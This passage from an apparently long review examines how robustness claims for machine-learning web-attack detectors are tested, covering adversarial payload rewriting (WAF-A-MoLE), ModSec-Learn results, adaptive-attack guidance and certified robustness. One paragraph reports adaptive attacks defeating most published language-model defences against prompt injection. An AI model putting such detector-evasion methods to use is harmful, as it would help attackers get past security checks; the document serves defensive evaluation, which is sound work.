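The lower limit is the true recall if the detector flagged as many broken payloads as possible, and the upper limit is the true recall if it flagged as few as possible. If 93 percent of the payloads work, a measured recall of 52.3 percent means a true recall between 49 and 56 percent. If only 44 percent work, as with the rule-based payloads of 2026, the true recall could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Miczek and colleagues altered each payload with one technique instead of two in a row, so more of theirs probably still worked, but without a count of working payloads the size of the weakness is uncertain.

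After training on the language model's rewrites as well as the original data, the random forest caught 98.8 percent of the altered payloads, a big improvement on this test. However, the language model had learned from the output of the same kinds of tools that produced the test payloads, so the detector may have learned to spot traces of those tools. If it flagged a broken payload because of such traces, the test would still count that as a successful detection.

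### Why an unchanged score says little

Gabbireddy and Saha also trained a random forest three times: on the original data, on that data plus all the generated payloads, and on that data plus only the payloads that had kept their behaviour. Accuracy was 99.87 percent with the original data alone and 99.84 percent with either set of payloads added.

A fifth of the 37,605 original samples would be about 7,521, including 2,684 attacks. The recall figures then correspond to 10 missed attacks without the generated payloads and 12 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers conclude that adding the payloads at this scale neither helped nor did material harm, and suggest that the payloads were too few to affect a classifier trained on so much other data.

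That conclusion is about ordinary accuracy. They ran no separate test on altered attacks that still worked, so the scores can't show whether the extra training made the classifier harder to evade. The 2025 random forest, for example, had an ordinary accuracy of 99.8 percent but missed nearly half of the altered payloads, regardless of how many of those still worked.

The ordinary test was probably easy as well. The dataset's counts of benign and malicious samples match those of the raw collection that Miczek and colleagues assembled a year earlier. When Miczek's group removed duplicates, the number of malicious payloads fell from 13,420 to 7,321. Gabbireddy and Saha don't mention removing duplicates, so many test attacks may have had copies in the training set. About three quarters of the benign samples in that collection came from the source code of two JavaScript libraries, which looks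 quite different from a list of attacks.

Even a test on all the rewritten payloads that passed the browser check would have been small, because the two language models produced only 37 between them. If the classifier had caught all 37, its true miss rate on such payloads could still have been about 8 percent. At the better model's success rate of 22 percent, getting 300 working payloads would take nearly 1,400 attempts, and the researchers would have to run each one in a browser.

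## What evidence supports a claim that a detector is robust

People call a detector robust for anything from scoring well on held-out data to withstanding an attacker who keeps rewriting an attack. These claims need different evidence. The table lists five such claims, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The detector separates this dataset | Recall and false positive rate on test data with no near-duplicates in the training set, alongside a simple baseline | The score drops sharply after somebody removes duplicates or corrects labels |
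| It works on other applications | The same measurements on sites and attack tools that supplied no training data, with the threshold unchanged | On one such site, recall falls or false alarms rise by more than chance would explain |
| Its false alarm rate is tolerable in live traffic | A limit stated in advance, and enough ordinary traffic to show that the rate is below it | A sample of live traffic with a rate clearly above the limit |
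| It withstands listed rewrites | Recall that counts an attack as caught only if the detector flags every listed version, and a check that those versions still work | A listed rewrite gets more attacks through than the claim allows |
| It withstands an adaptive attacker within a stated threat model | All of the above at a single threshold, plus a serious attempt to defeat this particular detector | An attack that the threat model permits succeeds more often than the claim allows |

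Evidence for a strong claim doesn't automatically support the weaker ones. For example, a detector that blocks every request withstands any attacker, but it also blocks all legitimate traffic. All the evidence therefore has to come from the same detector at the same threshold.

Musoke and colleagues have good evidence that their stacked ensemble separates attacks from benign queries in the Kaggle dataset. They also have some evidence about how it handles the rewrites they list, but they don't report checking that the rewritten queries still worked.

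Testing with an adaptive attacker can overturn a finding that a detector is robust. *WAF-A-MoLE* (2020) tested several SQL injection detectors by rewriting attacks, both at random and with a search guided by each detector's output. Every version of one detector, SQLiGoT, withstood the random rewriting, but the guided search evaded it.

### What the strongest claim requires

Evidence of robustness starts with a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For example, somebody who steals an administrator's password can get past any detector, but that isn't evidence of how well the detector recognises SQL injection. A usable threat model might allow the attacker 1,000 attempts per attack and any change to the payload that keeps the attack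 working, with only "blocked" or "passed" as feedback.

Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender can keep a small secret, as in cryptography, if it is easy to replace and the attacker can't work it out by querying the system. A detector's design doesn't qualify, because replacing it means building a new detector. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, provides a taxonomy for describing attackers in standard terms.

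The researchers should then set the threshold on separate data, at a false positive rate low enough for a real site, and keep it the same for both the ordinary and adversarial tests. Otherwise a detector could gain recall on altered attacks by flagging more requests of every kind, including harmless ones.

A claim of robustness needs to be tested with a strong attack. Carlini and colleagues warn against relying only on a particular fast, one-step method, which was not designed as a strong test, and against testing only with the attack used in training. Musoke and colleagues' figure of 99.77 percent comes from an internal test that used only this one-step method, which was also the attack used in training.

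A failed attack may also just be a badly run one. Carlini and colleagues suggest several checks:

- The attack should succeed against a similar model that lacks the defence.
- It should do better than random changes.
- Giving it more freedom should raise its success rate, which should eventually reach 100 percent.
- By the end of the test, doubling its number of steps should make no difference.

They also recommend combining the results of different attacks example by example instead of averaging them, since an attacker can use whichever one works.

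Altered payloads must still work as attacks, or the escape rate may partly measure how many payloads the changes broke. Researchers should report error counts and confidence intervals for both classes, and run the same attack against a simple baseline. They should also release their data, code and trained model. Carlini and colleagues mention one team that re-examined published defences and spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing them.

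They describe their checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient", since a useless defence could pass every item and some of the strongest defences fail at least one. The checklist is more useful for finding faults in a test than for certifying a detector.

### What later guidance adds

Later results support the advice to adapt the attack to the defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes attacks tailored to 13 published defences, and *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) reports that the attacks circumvented those defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences for language models, most of which were originally reported to have near-zero attack success rates. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12. Fixed attacks are still useful as a baseline measure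 of vulnerability, according to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

Other recent work is about the quality of the attacks. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) presents AttackBench, a benchmark that ranks attack implementations by how well they expose a model's weaknesses. It covers attacks that need gradients (calculations of how small changes to the input affect the output), so it doesn't directly suit a firewall whose rules either match or don't. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) argues for testing security classifiers with several gradient-free attacks, because these differ greatly in how many queries they make and what they change.

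### ModSec-Learn: better weights for existing rules

Two related studies of SQL injection come closer to these standards than most. Both start from ModSecurity with the OWASP Core Rule Set, in which each rule has a hand-set severity score from 2 to 5. The firewall adds up the scores of the rules a request matches and blocks the request if the total passes a threshold. Four "paranoia levels" determine how many rules are active.

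*ModSec-Learn* (Scano, Floris and colleagues, 2024) keeps the SQL injection rules but turns each into a yes-or-no feature for a classifier, which learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each match. The comparison with the original scoring is unusually informative because both systems use the same rule matches, so any difference in their results comes from how they combine them.

At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the rules caught 92.50 percent of attacks at the default level and 68.55 percent at the strictest. The best learned model, a random forest, caught 99.45 percent. Scano and colleagues report a relative improvement of more than 45 percent, measured against the strictest level, where the rules did worst. Over the default level, the gain is about 7 percentage points. That is still a big improvement, cutting misses from 375 to about 28 on 5,000 test attacks.

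The learned models also scored 92.50 percent when they used only the default level's rules. They improved only with the extra rules from the higher levels, which on their own had made the firewall worse by raising more false alarms.

This study had no adversarial test, so its results support only the claim that the detector separates the dataset.

### ModSec-AdvLearn: adding an attacker

In *ModSec-AdvLearn*, Floris, Scano and colleagues extended that work and added the missing test. They used the WAF-A-MoLE program to alter every attack in the test set, running it separately against each detector. They also retrained the learned models on a mix of ordinary and altered attacks, which is called adversarial training.

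The table gives recall at a 1 percent false positive rate on two datasets. SecSVM is a linear model that caps the weight of every rule so that no single match has too much influence.

| Detector | First dataset, ordinary | First dataset, adversarial | Second dataset, ordinary | Second dataset, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP rules, default level | 63.85% | 34.25% | 92.80% | 59.50% |
| OWASP rules, second level | 66.82% | 45.86% | 85.22% | 42.12% |
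| Random forest | 87.00% | 64.30% | 99.56% | 87.45% |
| Random forest, adversarial training | 87.22% | 84.90% | 99.65% | 95.07% |
| SecSVM | 82.58% | 58.68% | 99.50% | 98.26% |
| SecSVM, adversarial training | 84.15% | 81.84% | 99.65% | 98.41% |

The two random forests on the first dataset show why ordinary recall can't stand in for robustness. Their ordinary recall differs by about four attacks out of 2,000, but under attack one catches 64.30 percent and the other 84.90 percent, a gap nobody could have predicted from the ordinary scores.

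Floris and colleagues say that their best model is 85 percent more robust than the best rule setting. This is another relative gain; the absolute gain is 39 percentage points, from 45.86 to 84.90 percent. With 2,000 attacks in the test, sampling error is only about two points either way, so the improvement is real on this data.

Which defence works best depends on the dataset. On the second dataset, SecSVM reached 98.26 percent without adversarial training, higher than the random forest with adversarial training. On the first, SecSVM, again without adversarial training, fell to 58.68 percent, below the ordinary random forest.

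A small drop in recall can also mean a large increase in missed attacks. The adversarially trained random forest's recall fell from 99.65 to 95.07 percent on the second dataset, which means it missed about 99 attacks instead of 7.

### Is a 1 percent false positive rate tolerable?

A false positive rate of 1 percent is high for a firewall that blocks requests, although both papers call it reasonable and common in the literature. If false alarms occurred at random, 39 percent of visitors who made 50 legitimate requests would have at least one blocked. If one in 1,000 requests were an attack, only about 8 percent of the random forest's alarms would be real attacks, assuming the detection rate it had on the first dataset.

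The tests were also too small to establish a much lower false-alarm rate. The first dataset's test set had 2,000 benign queries and the second's had 5,000. Even with no false alarms, the rule of three would give upper limits of 0.15 and 0.06 percent, both well above one in 10,000 (0.01 percent).

Scano and colleagues collected 508,529 legitimate samples but kept only 25,000, to match the number of attacks. They could have tested the finished detector on the other 483,529. At a false positive rate of one in 10,000, the detector would raise about 48 false alarms on those samples, which is enough for a useful estimate of that rate.

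The researchers read recall off the test set's ROC curve at the 1 percent point, so they chose the threshold using the test data. This matters less than it might, because the ordinary and adversarial tests contain the same benign requests, so each detector has the same threshold in both. But 20 false alarms in 2,000 benign requests are compatible with a true rate of about 0.6 to 1.5 percent, so a site that adopted the threshold might not get the 1 percent false alarm rate it expected.

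The 63.85 percent figure isn't quite the recall of ModSecurity as installed, because the researchers kept the default level, which determines which rules are active, but varied the blocking threshold to reach 1 percent.

### How the data were built

The first dataset contains SQL queries in both classes, which probably explains why the default rules did so much worse there than on the second dataset. A rule that looks for SQL will often match harmless SQL. This makes the dataset a hard test in one respect, but visitors to a website seldom send whole database queries. Security testing tools generated the attacks, and a program generated the benign queries from a restricted grammar, which produces much less variety than people do.

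The second dataset takes its benign requests from real traffic and its attacks from HttpParams, a Kaggle file, a small existing collection and a testing tool that also disguised some of its payloads. The models' only input is which rules match, so they can't use the length of a request directly, but they could still learn that some rules tend to match text from one source. Some rules received negative weights, so a match makes the models treat a request as safer. Those weights could reflect how real visitors write, or just how the dataset was assembled.

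Both papers keep the training and test sets separate, but neither describes removing near-duplicates first. Floris and colleagues trained and tested on each of their two datasets separately, so the results don't show that a detector works on applications it wasn't trained on. Retraining for each site is reasonable, because the system is meant to learn from the traffic of the site it protects. In that case, the relevant test would train the detector on a site's earlier requests and test it on later ones.

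### Did the attack adapt to the final model?

Floris and colleagues ran the attack program afresh against each finished model instead of reusing altered payloads from training or from another detector. They allowed the program up to 2,000 queries and gave it access to the model's confidence score. An outsider attacking a real firewall would usually learn only whether it blocked the request, so in this respect the test was harsher than a real attack.

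In another respect the evaluation was lenient, because the same program supplied the altered attacks for both training and testing, which Carlini and colleagues warn against. Floris and colleagues argue that the two sets are independent because the program optimised each one separately. The payloads differ, but the program used the same kinds of change to produce both sets.

The paper's analysis of a linear model suggests why this matters. The attack program's changes stopped some rules from matching, left others unaffected and accidentally triggered a few more. Adversarial training shifted weight toward the unaffected rules and the accidentally triggered ones. Relying on the unaffected rules should help against many attackers, but relying on the accidentally triggered ones helps only against attackers who leave the same traces. Part of the measured robustness may therefore come from recognizing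 traces specific to that program. Testing with a different attack program, or with human experts who knew how the detector worked, would show how much.

The changes are designed to preserve an attack's effect, but the paper reports no test of the altered payloads against a database. If some no longer work, recall on working attacks could be higher or lower than reported.

Floris and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained models are still vulnerable to new attacks optimised against them. Their random forest let through 15.1 percent of the first dataset's attacks.

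### Can a finite test prove robustness?

No finite test can rule out an attack that nobody has tried. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack succeeds, while the attacker needs only one that works.

This is a good argument against calling a detector robust without qualification, but not against testing. A bounded claim can be useful and well supported. For example, Floris and colleagues' results support the claim that this attack program, with up to 2,000 queries, gets at most about 17 percent of attacks from this source past the random forest when the threshold flags 1 percent of the test's benign queries. The broader claim that no attacker with 2,000 queries can do better could still be refuted. If the model is public, that claim becomes more believable each time a capable person tries to refute it and fails.

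Another kind of bounded claim is about the attacker's cost. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) measures the cost of changing a phishing site's features to evade a detector. The median cost was 2 for all four models tested, on a scale where the lowest-cost changes are 1, even though the models' AUCs ranged from 0.979 to 0.995. A similar measure for web attacks could count the queries an attacker needs. A site owner could use that count to judge whether blocking a source after 20 refused requests is likely to help.

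### What formal guarantees can offer

A proof can cover attacks that nobody has tried. A robustness certificate for an input guarantees that the detector gives the same answer for every input in a stated set around it. Huang and colleagues produce such certificates for malware detection. Their set contains every file that can be made from the original with at most r single-byte insertions, deletions or replacements.

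Their method makes many copies of a file and deletes each byte from each copy with probability p. An ordinary detector classifies the copies. Let μ be the share it calls malicious, and suppose the system flags the file if that share is at least ν. If an attacker replaces r bytes, the random deletions remove all of them with probability pʳ, and the detector then sees exactly what it would have seen before. The attacker can therefore lower the malicious share by at most 1 − pʳ. The file is still flagged if μ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ ν, which gives

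r ≤ log(1 + ν − μ) / log p

Huang and colleagues prove that this bound also holds for insertions and deletions. With p = 99.5 percent, μ = 99 percent and ν = 50 percent, the guarantee covers 134 edits. In practice, μ is estimated from a sample of copies, so the certificate holds only with high probability. On a well-known malware detector, the method achieved a certified accuracy of 91 percent at 128 bytes.

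This works less well on web payloads because they are short. Even if every copy gets a malicious vote, guaranteeing robustness to six edits at ν = 50 percent requires a p of at least 89 percent. That leaves six or seven characters of a 60-character payload, which is rarely enough to recognise an attack. Lowering ν would make fewer deletions necessary, but would probably cause more false alarms.

Results for ordinary text are correspondingly modest. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) uses a method that needs no random copies. On a dataset of news articles, the method verified that the model's answer stays correct under any single-character edit for 38.80 percent of texts, and under any two such edits for 13.93 percent.

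The number of edits is also a poor measure for web attacks, since a rewritten attack can differ in dozens of characters and still do the same thing. A certificate that covers a list of rewriting rules would fit better. Huang and colleagues mention an earlier method of this kind, but it is practical only for short lists and one type of recurrent network. No certificate of either kind seems to have been published for a web payload detector.

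A valid certificate doesn't guarantee that the detector's answer is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that an input that has already fooled a model can also receive a certificate. A detector that passes every request would earn an unlimited certificate for each one without detecting any attacks. The useful figure is certified recall, reported with the false positive rate. Certified recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags and provably keeps flagging.

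Some narrower robustness properties can be verified for every possible input. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) trained detectors of Twitter spam and of websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency to satisfy such properties. One is that increasing a chosen suspicious feature can never make an input look safer. A spam detector with five verified properties had 5.4 percent lower recall and a 0.1 percent higher false positive rate than an unrestricted model.

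ModSecurity's original scoring has a similar property. All its severity scores are positive, so matching an extra rule can only raise the total. The learned models with negative weights don't have that guarantee. Requiring weights of zero or more would restore the guarantee, but an attacker could still look for a version of the attack that matches fewer rules.

Normalisation provides another small guarantee, and this one applies to web payloads. If normalisation makes two requests identical, the detector must classify them the same way, even if nobody has tested them. This is why two of Musoke and colleagues' rewrites had no effect. The guarantee doesn't cover changes that survive normalisation, such as the rewrite that lowered their detector's recall the most.
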